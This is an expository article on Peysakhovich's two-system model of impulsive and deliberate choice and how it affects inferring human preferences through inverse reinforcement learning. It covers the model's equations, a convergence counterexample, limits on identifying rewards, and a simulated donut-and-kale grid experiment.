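# Peysakhovich's Model of System 1 and System 2 Agents and the Inference of Human Preferences

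## The problem of learning what people want from what they do

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, proposed a way to infer a person's goals from their behaviour when two decision processes produce that behaviour, one fast and impulsive, the other slow and deliberate. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all work on the general problem of inferring what people value from their choices. Designers of recommender systems face this problem when they use past clicks to pick the next item, and so does anyone building an automated assistant.

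Peysakhovich's running example is a dieter who has to choose between a donut and a kale smoothie. If the dieter eats the donut, a machine watching might conclude that the person likes donuts better than kale and would welcome more of them. It might instead conclude that the person wants to keep to the diet, gave in, and would be glad of fewer donuts in the kitchen. The choice is consistent with both explanations, and help that suits one does harm if the other is true. The machine's conclusion will depend on the theory of human choice that its designer has built in.

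### Rewards, plans and the rational actor

Researchers usually write a problem like the dieter's as a Markov decision process, a model of choices made in sequence. It consists of states (say, where on the street the dieter is standing), actions (walk on, turn back, go in), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that, for any given action, what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the dieter got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

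The model makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. Economists call this exponential discounting. The value of a policy is the reward now, plus γ times the reward one period later, plus γ² times the reward after that, and so on, averaged over the possible random outcomes. A perfect planner follows the policy with the highest value, and reinforcement learning provides methods for finding it.

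A dieter starts two blocks from a donut shop and five blocks from a juice bar in the same direction, and each block takes one period to walk. If a donut gives reward D and a smoothie gives reward K, then at the start the donut is worth γ²D and the smoothie γ⁵K. The planner walks past the donut shop when γ³K is greater than D. If γ is 0.9, the smoothie's reward must be more than about 1.37 times the donut's.

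Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. The analyst sees the walk and looks for rewards that would make it a good plan. If a dieter stops at the donut shop, K must be below 1.37D, and if the dieter walks on, K must be above it. A single walk yields only an inequality, but walks from other starting points narrow the range. If the same person starts two blocks from the juice bar and five from the donut shop and still goes for the donuts, then D must exceed 1.37K, and the person seems to value donuts more than juice.

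Analysts usually infer what people want from what they do by using the rational-actor model, which works only for a particular kind of person. According to Peysakhovich, the model assumes that people have one fixed reward function, discount the future exponentially, and can work out an optimal plan. In practice, analysts relax the last assumption slightly by allowing for random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) points out that this is not enough, because people depart from the optimal plan systematically. For example, if someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an analyst who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that they want to smoke, however well the model predicts their next cigarette.

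### Why the assumptions fail

People plan to start a diet, go to the gym or quit smoking tomorrow, then put it off again when tomorrow comes, even though they have learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it cannot happen to a rational actor. An exponential discounter choosing between $100 after 30 days and $110 after 31 compares 100γ³⁰ with 110γ³¹, and prefers the $110 if 1.1γ is greater than 1. On day 30 the comparison is between 100 and 110γ, which gives the same condition. The person therefore makes the same choice a month ahead and on the day, whatever the discount factor γ is.

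Under hyperbolic discounting, the answers can differ. In the simple version that Evans and colleagues use for this example, the value of a reward d days away is its amount divided by 1 + d. $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. From a month off, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the person would rather wait. But when day 30 arrives, the values are 100 and 55, and the person takes the $100. The preference reverses because the first day of delay halves the value, while the thirty-first reduces it by only about 3 percent. Few people are so impatient that they would value $199 tomorrow below $100 today, as this formula implies, but dividing by 1 + kd produces the same reversal for any k above 0.1.

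People also pay to take options away from themselves. In Peysakhovich's example, someone hires a personal trainer to force them out of bed at 6 a.m. for a workout. A rational actor would never do this, since they could simply carry out the plan they made the day before. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, ran a three-week field experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most were willing to give up substantial payments to set themselves incentives to stay sober. Drivers randomly assigned such incentives drank less during the day, though no less overall, and saved 50 percent more.

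But self-binding is a less reliable sign of inner conflict than it seems. In a study of gym attendance, *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) found little association between taking up a commitment contract and being time-inconsistent. Making people more aware of their inconsistency lowered demand for contracts, the opposite of what the theory predicts. About half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more often also took one to go less often. Anyone who inferred a signer's deeper goals from each such contract would often be wrong.

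### The two-system account and the dispute over it

The two-system account offers a cause for the reversal that hyperbolic discounting describes. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless and relies on rules of thumb, while system 2 is slow, reflective and effortful. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. In the version Peysakhovich adopts from neuroscience, system 1 suggests an action and system 2 can change it, at a cost. When the choice concerns only the future, the cost is small and the person signs up for kale. When the donut is on the table, the cost is larger and the person may well eat it.

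The two systems could come to value different things because they learn differently. On one view that Peysakhovich cites, system 1 learns from direct experience of reward, so after a few donuts it assigns donuts a high value, and the penalty for breaking a diet comes too late to affect that value. System 2 plans with a model of the world and can take that penalty into account.

Researchers have long disputed whether people really have two such systems, and some of the objections to the labels come from psychologists who popularized them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) wrote that they had both stopped using "System 1" and "System 2" because the terms suggest exactly two systems in the brain, whereas "System 1" covers many autonomous processes. They still distinguished two types of processing. Type 2 processing uses working memory and lets a person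 think through hypothetical situations, while Type 1 processing doesn't require working memory. In their view, speed, consciousness and bias often correlate with this distinction but don't define it. Type 1 processing supplies a default response and Type 2 processing sometimes intervenes, as in Peysakhovich's model.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, also wanted to drop the two types. They argued that nobody has shown that the supposed marks of each type (whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional or controllable) vary together, and that there is good reason to think they do not. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, objected that current theorists no longer assume this and need only one defining feature to distinguish the types. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature that correlates with no others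 predicts nothing, and they quoted passages in which their critics still listed the correlated features. Their criticism is fair, but it does not apply to Peysakhovich's model, because two reward functions and a cost of control yield definite predictions about behaviour, whether or not those predictions are correct.

De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, found no good evidence to decide whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and thought the answer would not help psychologists anyway. Dewey replied in a commentary that the answer would help if the question is whether thinking uses one type of algorithm or two.

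Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested something close to that question in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. They had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, using advice from four experts of stated reliability. They told about half to decide quickly and intuitively, and the rest to reflect and take their time. The deliberators were slower and chose better, but they showed no shift towards step-by-step rules, and one model of parallel processing fitted most people best under both instructions. The task involved no temptation, so the result bears more on how people weigh evidence than on whether a dieter has conflicting goals. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in their September review *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, still find broad agreement that there are two modes of processing and continuing debate over whether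 these are two distinct systems.

Peysakhovich's model does not depend on resolving that uncertainty. It requires that people behave as if they were trading off two reward functions, however the brain does this. In a footnote, he disclaims any "homunculi literally fighting within an individual's head"; he speaks of desires and conflict only to convey the intuition.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that may pose a more serious problem for the model. In these experiments, people answer immediately, under time pressure or while doing a second task, and then answer again after thinking it over. Those whose final answer is the one theorists attribute to deliberation have typically given it the first time too. If dieting works the same way, a practised dieter chooses kale without a struggle, and an analyst who assumes the dieter made an effort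 to override an impulse is wrong. The experiments cover reasoning problems, moral dilemmas and the sharing of money, so applying their results to diets remains conjecture.

### Why two systems rather than hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter is in effect a series of selves, one for each period, and predicting the person's behavior requires solving a game between them. A two-system model has two selves that persist from one period to the next. Peysakhovich sees two major advantages in this.

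Peysakhovich argues that the two-system model has a wider scope than hyperbolic discounting, which applies only to trade-offs between now and later, because the two systems also seem to differ over risk, altruism and moral questions. The evidence for these other differences has weakened since he wrote. De Neys cites an analysis of many experiments in which limiting people's deliberation raised generous choices by 3.1 percent on average. Some theorists hold that people are selfish on impulse and generous on reflection, and others hold the reverse. Peysakhovich's own simulations cover only choices over time, so they do not show that the model has this wider scope.

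The model also provides a single standard of welfare. Suppose an app offers on Monday to block food deliveries on Tuesday night. The person accepts on Monday but is furious about it on Tuesday, and the hyperbolic model gives no way to decide which judgment counts. In a two-system model, system 2 has the same reward function on both days, so we can use that function to judge whether the block leaves the person better or worse off. As Peysakhovich says, this requires assuming that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. That is a large assumption. One could object that the impulsive side is part of the person too, and observing more behaviour would not settle the matter.

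### The author and the aims of the paper

Peysakhovich came to the subject from economics. His 2013 Harvard dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, ends with an essay on how people with two selves can use contracts to stick to their plans. He showed that fines for giving in to temptation and rewards for resisting it can both substitute for a binding commitment, but that fines create a new temptation to cancel the contract. According to Pacific Standard's *Alexander Peysakhovich’s Theory on Artificial Intelligence*, one of his advisers was Drew Fudenberg, co-author of the dual-self model that the essay builds on.

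He then worked on Facebook's News Feed before moving to the company's AI laboratory, Facebook AI Research. He was working there when the paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Honolulu in January 2019. On his web page, Peysakhovich described his research as applying insights from behavioural economics to the design of artificial agents. The paper's intended application was an assistant that observes people, infers their goals and helps them achieve those goals.

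Peysakhovich gives system 1 some foresight, whereas many earlier dual-self models gave it no concern for the future. He adapts standard reinforcement learning algorithms to compute plans for a person with both systems in any Markov decision process. He then shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can badly mislead an analyst about this person's goals. Finally, he adapts a simple IRL method to recover the goals of both systems, or to test for dual-system behaviour. His evidence is mathematical argument and simulated walks on a small grid containing a donut and a smoothie. He did not study human subjects or build an assistant.

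## Modelling a person as two systems and computing their plans

Peysakhovich starts with a single choice of snack, a donut or kale. System 1's reward function, r1, gives the donut 1 and the kale 0. System 2's reward function, r2, takes the diet into account and gives the donut −1 and the kale 1. Left alone, system 1 would eat the donut. System 2 can override it, but this incurs a cognitive control cost equal to ψ (psi) times the reward that system 1 loses. A higher ψ means that self-control is harder for this person.

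The dieter picks whichever snack is worth more to system 2 after control costs. The donut needs no override and is worth −1. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, because system 1 loses a reward of 1. So the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2.

If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system discounts the outcome at its own rate, with γ1 smaller than γ2. The donut is worth −γ2 and the kale γ2 − ψγ1, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ2/γ1. Peysakhovich's simulations set γ2 to 0.99 and γ1 to 0.6, which makes this limit 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today but chooses kale for tomorrow, even though both systems discount exponentially. Each further period of delay multiplies the limit by 1.65, so it is about 5.4 when the snacks are two periods away. With ψ = 5, the value used in the simulations, the dieter chooses kale only if both snacks are at least two periods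 away.

### From one choice to a plan

In Peysakhovich's account, earlier economic models by Thaler and Shefrin (1981) and Fudenberg and Levine (2006) split a person's decisions between a planner and a doer, and the planner can act only by changing the doer's utility function. In a later model by Fudenberg and Levine (2012), the doer can look ahead, but both selves have the same tastes and the model covers only simple situations. Peysakhovich adds the costly override from neuroscience and lets the two selves differ in both tastes and patience.

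The control cost is harder to define when choices come in sequence. The control cost of walking past a donut shop is whatever system 1 would have gained by going in, which depends on what happens afterwards. Peysakhovich offers two assumptions about what system 1 expects. A naive system 1 expects to get its way from the next step on, however often system 2 has overruled it before. A sophisticated system 1 correctly expects system 2 to keep overruling it.

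To write these down, let V1*(s) be the value to system 1 of being in state s if it always got its way, and let Q1*(s, a) be its value if the person takes action a now and system 1 gets its way afterwards. The difference between them is what a naive system 1 thinks it loses by a. If the policy π picks action a in state s and leads to the next state s′, its value with a naive system 1 is

V_naive(s, π) = r2(s, a) − ψ[V1*(s) − Q1*(s, a)] + γ2 V_naive(s′, π),

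averaged over the possible next states. (The published equation has s in place of s′ at the end, a misprint.) The person pays a control cost at every step that departs from system 1's suggestion.

Finding the best policy takes two rounds of standard reinforcement learning. The first ignores system 2 and computes V1* and Q1* as if system 1 were a rational actor on its own. These values determine the control cost of every action in every state. The second round subtracts these costs from r2 and solves the resulting problem, which also has a single reward function and a single discount factor.

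With a sophisticated system 1, the cost covers the whole plan at once:

V_soph(s, π) = V2(s, π) − ψ[V1*(s) − V1(s, π)].

Here V1(s, π) and V2(s, π) are the values of following π for each system. Since V1*(s) is the same for every plan, the compromise policy maximises V2 + ψV1.

No single recursive equation describes that sum, because its two parts shrink at different rates as rewards recede. Peysakhovich's Algorithm 1 deals with this by keeping a separate running estimate of V1 and V2 for every state. It sweeps through the states again and again. In each state it scores every action by

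r2 + ψr1 + γ2V2(s′) + ψγ1V1(s′),

picks the action with the highest score, and updates both estimates as if the person will take that action. (A later formula in the paper leaves out ψ, another misprint.)

The two assumptions give different values for the same option. In one of Peysakhovich's examples, tomorrow's lunch will include a donut, and the dieter can pay today to have kale on offer as well. If ψ is above 2, the dieter would eat the donut anyway, so the option is worth nothing. Now suppose that ψ = 1 and only system 2 cares about the price. A naive system 1 doesn't object to the purchase because it expects to eat the donut regardless, but the dieter then incurs the full control cost of 1 tomorrow. The option is therefore worth γ2(2 − ψ), or 0.99. A sophisticated system 1 knows today that the purchase will lose it the donut, so it resists now, but less strongly because the donut is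 a day away. The option is then worth 2γ2 − ψγ1, or 1.38.

### Routes around the donut

Peysakhovich then simulates a walk on a grid. The agent starts in a corner and can move in four directions, and the walk ends when it reaches the donut or the kale. System 1's ideal policy goes straight to the donut, and system 2's takes the shortest path to the kale. Both compromise policies take a detour to the kale. The agent gives the donut "a very wide berth" when system 1 is naive, and "walks exactly one step away" when system 1 is sophisticated.

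Peysakhovich explains the difference between a naive and a sophisticated system 1 with a smaller problem. A person can stop now or go on to a second step, where they can stop or eat a donut. Suppose stopping is worth 0 to both systems and ψ is 0.8, so that the person will refuse the donut at the second step. A naive system 1 expects to eat it. Stopping at once therefore carries a penalty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stopping at the second step carries a penalty of 0.8, or 0.79 after discounting, so it is better to stop at once. A sophisticated system 1 knows that the person will refuse the donut, so going on does not make it expect one, and the person is indifferent about when to stop.

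On the grid, the person must also avoid places where they would give in. The figures here assume that the donut's reward arrives with the move onto its square. At ψ = 5, a sophisticated agent two moves from the donut scores the donut at −0.99 + 5 × 0.6 = 2.01, and no route to the kale scores above 1. Three moves away, the donut scores 0.82, and kale within twenty moves scores higher. The agent must therefore stay at least three moves from the donut. The "one step" in Peysakhovich's description presumably counts from the edge of the area where the agent would give in. This area is larger with a naive system 1. An agent three moves from the donut would then eat it unless the kale were on the next square, because the control costs of walking away outweigh the gain.

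Some algebra that is not in the paper shows what drives the wide berth. Peysakhovich does observe that an agent with a naive system 1 amounts to a rational agent with an altered reward, namely r2 minus the control cost. Since Q1*(s, a) is r1 plus γ1V1*(s′), that altered reward equals

r2 + ψr1 − ψ(γ2 − γ1)V1*(s′) + [γ2ψV1*(s′) − ψV1*(s)].

The terms in square brackets never affect a choice. Their sum along a walk, discounted by γ2, depends only on where the walk began, because each step's gain cancels the next step's loss. Adding such terms is known as potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes it as shifting the value of all actions in a state by the same amount, so that their ranking stays the same.

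This leaves a rational agent with discount factor γ2. Its reward is r2 + ψr1, minus a penalty of ψ(γ2 − γ1)V1*(s′) whenever it enters a state s′ that tempts system 1. With the simulation's numbers, the penalty is 1.95 for stepping onto a square beside the donut, 1.17 for a square one step further away and 0.70 for a square two steps further away. Kale is worth only 1, and each extra step needed to reach it reduces that value by about 1 percent, so a long detour is worthwhile.

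This makes the agent with a naive system 1 less irrational than it looks. Its route conflicts with the rational-actor model only if the analyst assumes that rewards come from the donut and the kale alone. An analyst who could attach a reward to every square would fit the route perfectly and conclude that the person dislikes being near donuts. That conclusion isn't absurd, and Gul and Pesendorfer's (2001) theory of temptation is also based on a dislike of being tempted. The route alone therefore can't show that the person has two systems, which matters for anyone trying to recover rewards from it.

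If γ1 equals γ2, the penalty disappears and the sophisticated objective V2 + ψV1 becomes the value of a single reward, r2 + ψr1, with a single discount factor. Both kinds of agent are then the same rational actor, even if the two systems value donuts very differently. All the time inconsistency in the model therefore comes from the two systems' difference in patience.

Peysakhovich left open which kind of system 1 people have. He thought the naive one was psychologically more plausible, and pointed out that the two make different predictions precise enough to test. An experimenter could, for example, start people at different distances from a temptation and see where they stop giving in, or ask what they would pay for tomorrow's kale. In practice ψ and both discount factors would also be unknown, so a single distance or price would not be enough to tell which kind people have.

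### When the sweeps never settle

Peysakhovich states that each sweep of Algorithm 1 finds a better policy, as in standard value iteration, so the algorithm converges to the optimal policy in any finite problem. This is not true in general. The following counterexample is not from the paper.

Suppose someone has an unpleasant task, such as filing a tax return. Doing it gives r1 = −1 and r2 = 1 and ends the problem. Waiting gives both systems 0 and changes nothing. The discount factors are still 0.99 for system 2 and 0.6 for system 1, and ψ is 0.5. Under the sophisticated objective, V2 + ψV1, doing the task now is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing it next period is worth 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.69, because system 1 heavily discounts tomorrow's unpleasantness. Never doing it is worth 0.

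The person can follow only two fixed rules, doing the task or waiting, and neither is stable. If the rule is to do the task, it is better to wait one period and then do it. If the rule is to wait, the task will never get done, so it is better to do it now.

The algorithm repeats the same cycle, but more slowly. Starting from zero, it picks "do" on the first sweep. On the second, waiting is worth 0.69, so it picks "wait", and it keeps doing so while the imagined date of the task moves further away. The value of waiting rises to 0.92 at the seventh sweep, then declines as system 2's discounting gradually reduces the value of finishing. On sweep 70 waiting is worth just under 0.5, and the algorithm picks "do" again, as it does every 69 sweeps after that. Since the program stops only when its estimates settle, it would run forever.

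In ordinary value iteration, improving what comes next can never make the present worse, because one discount factor applies throughout. With two discount factors, this guarantee fails. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, cite an older counterexample by Sobel that shows the same failure. One policy can do better than another from every state, yet do worse once both are preceded by the same first step. They also mention the µAgent, a learning model by Kurth-Nelson and Redish that combines many simple learners to produce hyperbolic discounting. Peysakhovich offers his sophisticated objective as a foundation for that model. According to Lesmana and Pun, it is unknown in what sense the µAgent's learned policy is optimal.

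The difficulty comes from the objective, so a better program would not remove it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example that also adds two values with different discount factors. Play yields 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work yields 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, while playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, faces the same choice tomorrow, and ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00. Pitis proves that, under a few standard axioms of rational choice, no time-consistent preference can combine arbitrary objectives with different discount factors if its rewards depend only on the current state and action.

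For the tax return, the best plan as judged today is to wait six periods and then do it. To follow this plan, the person has to remember how long they have waited. Skalse and Abate call someone who sticks to the original plan resolute. A naive planner makes the best plan afresh each day, without foreseeing that they will revise it, and so puts off the tax return forever. (A naive system 1, by contrast, is one that mispredicts system 2.) A sophisticated planner looks for a rule that they will still want to follow when the time comes. In this example, no deterministic rule based on the state alone meets this condition.

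Limiting the number of steps solves the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a stable deterministic rule then exists for any discount function. They assume a single reward function, but their proof uses backward induction, which works just as well with two. This method finds the choice for the last period first, then the choice for the period before it given that answer, and so on back to the present. Lesmana and Pun base a learning algorithm on the same principle for problems with a fixed end.

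In the tax return example, the sweeps of Algorithm 1 are a backward induction, and the sweep number is the number of chances left. The first sweep covers the last chance, when the person does the task. With 69 chances left they put it off until the last one, and with 70 they do it at once. This plan is odd but definite. The algorithm fails only when there is no last chance to start from.

Another solution is to let the person randomise, which Peysakhovich rules out for simplicity. If they do the tax return with a probability of about 1 percent in each period, doing it and waiting are both worth exactly 0.5, so they have no reason to change the rule. The task stays undone for about 95 periods on average, and the person is no better off by their own objective than if they had done it on the first day. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov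 Decision Processes*, prove that stable randomised rules exist for a wide class of such problems. In one of their examples, which is in continuous time and averages two exponential discount functions, no deterministic rule is stable.

Noise in people's choices can have a similar effect. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds independent random shocks to the value of each option and proves that a stable rule then exists for sophisticated planners with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting.

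But a program can fail to find a stable rule even when one exists. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, construct a two-state problem in which a person can accept a loss to leave a situation that brings a loss every period. The discount function is the average of 0.99ᵏ and 0.01ᵏ. Peysakhovich's objective produces the same function, up to scale, when both systems have the same rewards and ψ is 1. A small bonus for randomising keeps the choices smooth. Cao and Wang use policy iteration, which works out the full value of a policy before revising it, rather than the single-step updates of Algorithm 1. In this problem, policy iteration alternates forever between leaving almost at once and hardly ever leaving, with estimated values of about −3 and −51. Cao and Wang also prove that the method converges quickly when discounting is strong enough.

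## Inferring both systems' goals from behaviour

Peysakhovich infers a person's goals by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that would make the person's observed actions most probable. The donut example has four unknown rewards, because each system has its own reward for the donut and for the kale.

### Scoring a guess

The analyst guesses the four rewards, written together as θ, and computes the plan of a person who has them. This also yields a value Q(s, a) for every action in every state. With a naive system 1, Q comes from the altered reward, r2 minus the control cost. With a sophisticated one, it is the score that Algorithm 1 gives each action. People sometimes slip, so the analyst converts these values into probabilities with a softmax:

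Pr(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/β),

where the sum covers every available action a′. The temperature β sets how often the person slips. At 0.01, the value in the simulations, an action worth 0.01 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. A step directly away from the kale wastes two moves, which costs about 0.02, so a walker far from the donut steps towards the kale about seven times as often as away from it. Two moves from the donut, a sophisticated agent values the donut at least 1 above any route to the kale. The odds of going for it are then more than e¹⁰⁰ to one.

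The score of the guess is its log likelihood, the sum of log Pr(a | s, θ) over all observed steps. A step with probability one half adds −0.69, and a nearly impossible step adds a large negative number. The analyst then tries other rewards and keeps those with the highest score.

The search is slow because each guess requires a new plan. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the work in each step of policy iteration grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure. Doubling the height and width of a grid would then multiply the work in each step by about 64.

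Peysakhovich also found that methods that improve a guess through small local changes ended at very poor solutions. An example that is not in the paper suggests why. Someone outside a café can stay there, which gives system 2 a reward of 0.5, or go in and choose between a donut and kale one period later. System 1 is sophisticated. If ψ times its reward for the donut is just below 2, the person would choose kale, and going in is worth 0.99. If the product is just above 2, the person would eat the donut, and going in is worth −0.99 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.21. If the analyst saw the person go in, moving the guessed product from just below 2 to just above it lowers the log likelihood of that step from almost 0 to −29. Where the likelihood is high, it is also nearly flat, so its slope gives the search no direction.

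He therefore used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses. It makes new ones by adding the difference between two guesses to a third, and keeps a new guess if it scores better than the one it would replace. The method does not need the slope of the score and can get past abrupt changes in it, but it requires computing many more plans and does not guarantee the best answer.

Peysakhovich left faster methods to future research. One method, developed by Hotz and Miller and described by Rawat and Rust, estimates the person's policy directly from the data, so the analyst need not solve for a new plan at every guess. It should also work for a sophisticated system 1 if the analyst knows the discount factors. Once the policy is fixed, V1 and V2 are linear in the rewards, and any local maximum of the log likelihood is also a global maximum. The method is harder to apply to a naive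 system 1, because that system's expectations depend on a policy that the person never carries out.

### The donut experiment

Peysakhovich tested the method on the grid with the donut and the kale, keeping the same rewards and ψ = 5. He simulated one set of data from agents with a naive system 1 and another from agents with a sophisticated one. For each set he sampled 50 walks at a temperature of 0.01, starting anywhere on the grid except the two food squares. He fitted three models to both sets, gave them the true discount factors, and averaged the results over 16 repetitions.

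| Model fitted | Data from naive system 1 | Data from sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Agent likes donuts | Agent likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong preferences |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Correct order of preferences | Only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model goes wrong because agents who start near the donut eat it, while a rational actor who got no reward from donuts would walk past. The model can fit this behaviour only by giving the donut a positive reward, and more data of the same kind would strengthen the mistake. A designer who relied on this estimate would offer donuts to the dieter.

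Peysakhovich doesn't explain why the naive model fails on sophisticated data while fitting the sophisticated model to naive data does less harm. One possible reason is that sophisticated agents walk fairly close to the donut. Under the naive model, a strong craving would keep them much further away. Fitting that model may therefore result in a weaker craving for system 1 and a liking for donuts in system 2, to explain why agents eat them at close range. The sophisticated model can fit naive agents, who give in over a larger area, with a stronger craving.

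Nobody yet knows which kind of system 1 people have, so the sophisticated model looks like the safer default, though the evidence for this comes from one grid and one set of parameters. The experiment shows that an analyst can infer both systems' goals from behaviour when they have the right model and discount factors and know that only two squares carry rewards, but none of these conditions is guaranteed with real data.

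### What the walks leave open

Some questions remain open even with unlimited data. System 1's reward enters the model only as ψr1, so doubling r1 and halving ψ doesn't change the person's behaviour. An analyst therefore can't distinguish a strong craving that is easy to control from a weak craving that is hard to control. Similarly, multiplying r2, ψr1 and β by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

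A more serious problem arises if the two discount factors are equal, because both kinds of agent are then the same rational actor, with reward r2 + ψr1. The naive agent's reward also has potential-shaping terms, but these cancel in the softmax. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule that behaviour determines a reward only up to such a state-dependent potential. In the donut example, the combined rewards are 4 for the donut and 1 for the kale. The person could be a dieter with a strong craving, whose r2 is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale, or someone with no craving whose system 2 values donuts at 4. Both would behave identically and slip equally often.

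The method therefore depends on the difference in discount factors, which Peysakhovich supplied. Suppose the dieter makes a binding choice between a donut and kale that will arrive t periods later. The donut's advantage over the kale is

D(t) = −2γ2ᵗ + 5γ1ᵗ,

where −2 is the difference in system 2's rewards and 5 is ψ times the difference in system 1's. With the true discount factors, D(0) is 3 and D(1) is 1.02. An analyst who could measure both numbers would recover system 2's preference as

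(D(1) − γ1D(0)) / (γ2 − γ1) = (1.02 − 1.8) / 0.39 = −2.

If the discount factors are equal, this formula divides by zero. If the analyst wrongly assumes that system 1's discount factor, γ1, is 0.3, the answer is +0.17. System 2 then appears to prefer donuts, which reverses the conclusion about what the person wants on reflection.

Skalse and Abate prove a broader limit for people who don't discount exponentially. Their theorems concern a single reward function, so they apply directly to the two-system model only when both systems have the same rewards. In that case, if system 1 is sophisticated, the compromise policy multiplies a reward t periods away by (γ2ᵗ + ψγ1ᵗ)/(1 + ψ). With the simulation's numbers, this factor is 0.665 for a reward one period away, compared with 0.99 for system 2 alone.

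Their result covers nearly every environment in which all walks must end within a fixed number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but implies a different optimal policy for an exponential discounter whose first-period discount factor differs from the person's. An analyst with a complete record of the person's choices in one such environment therefore could not determine what system 2 would do on its own. If the analyst also lets the systems have different rewards, all these rival explanations remain possible, along with new ones.

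The donut experiment avoids this difficulty by assuming that every square without food has a reward of zero. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any move. In a real application, someone would have to decide which states or moves can have nonzero rewards, and the inferred goals could depend on that decision.

### Separating goals from biases

All of this assumes that the person has two systems and a cost of control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst could infer without that assumption. They treat a person as a reward function combined with a planner, meaning any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Every reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

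Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of goals and planner may not work, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, they want to perform exactly the actions they do perform. In a third, they hate each of those actions and always pick what they like least. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives the same behaviour with almost no added complexity. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Watching the person in more environments may not remove the ambiguity.

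Peysakhovich's sophisticated model contains a small example of this. The agent maximises V2 + ψV1, and dividing by ψ gives V1 + V2/ψ, which leads to the same choices. The dieter's behaviour therefore also fits a person whose real goal is immediate pleasure and who loses some utility by overriding a habit of patient restraint. No behavioural experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. An analyst who treats the patient system as the person's true self is making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

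A bias can make an agent's rewards easier to infer if the analyst already knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from rational planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting, in 20 small random decision problems. For seven of the eight, an analyst who knew the bias could infer the rewards better than from a perfectly rational agent, for at least one strength of the bias.

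In their driving example, a planner that looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever its preferred speed, so its behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A planner that looks only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if it cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges. Slips also help reveal preferences. A dieter who always picks the donut reveals only that D(0) is positive, whereas one who sometimes picks kale reveals how large D(0) is.

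Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random slips could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming rationality. This is encouraging for an analyst who uses the two-system model with rough estimates of ψ and γ1, although Chan and colleagues didn't simulate two-system agents. The finding doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the analyst still needs a way to learn the type of bias.

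### Estimating preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues had already tried to infer people's preferences and biases together. Their model considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, tendency to make mistakes and strength of hyperbolic discounting, and computes how probable each is given the observed routes. In one example, an agent goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a longer route that avoids a donut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and can explain the detour only as noise.

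When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. But it shows that many people don't simply assume that someone prefers what they choose most often. Human judges can also be wrong about other people's goals, and Evans and colleagues called for better standards of comparison.

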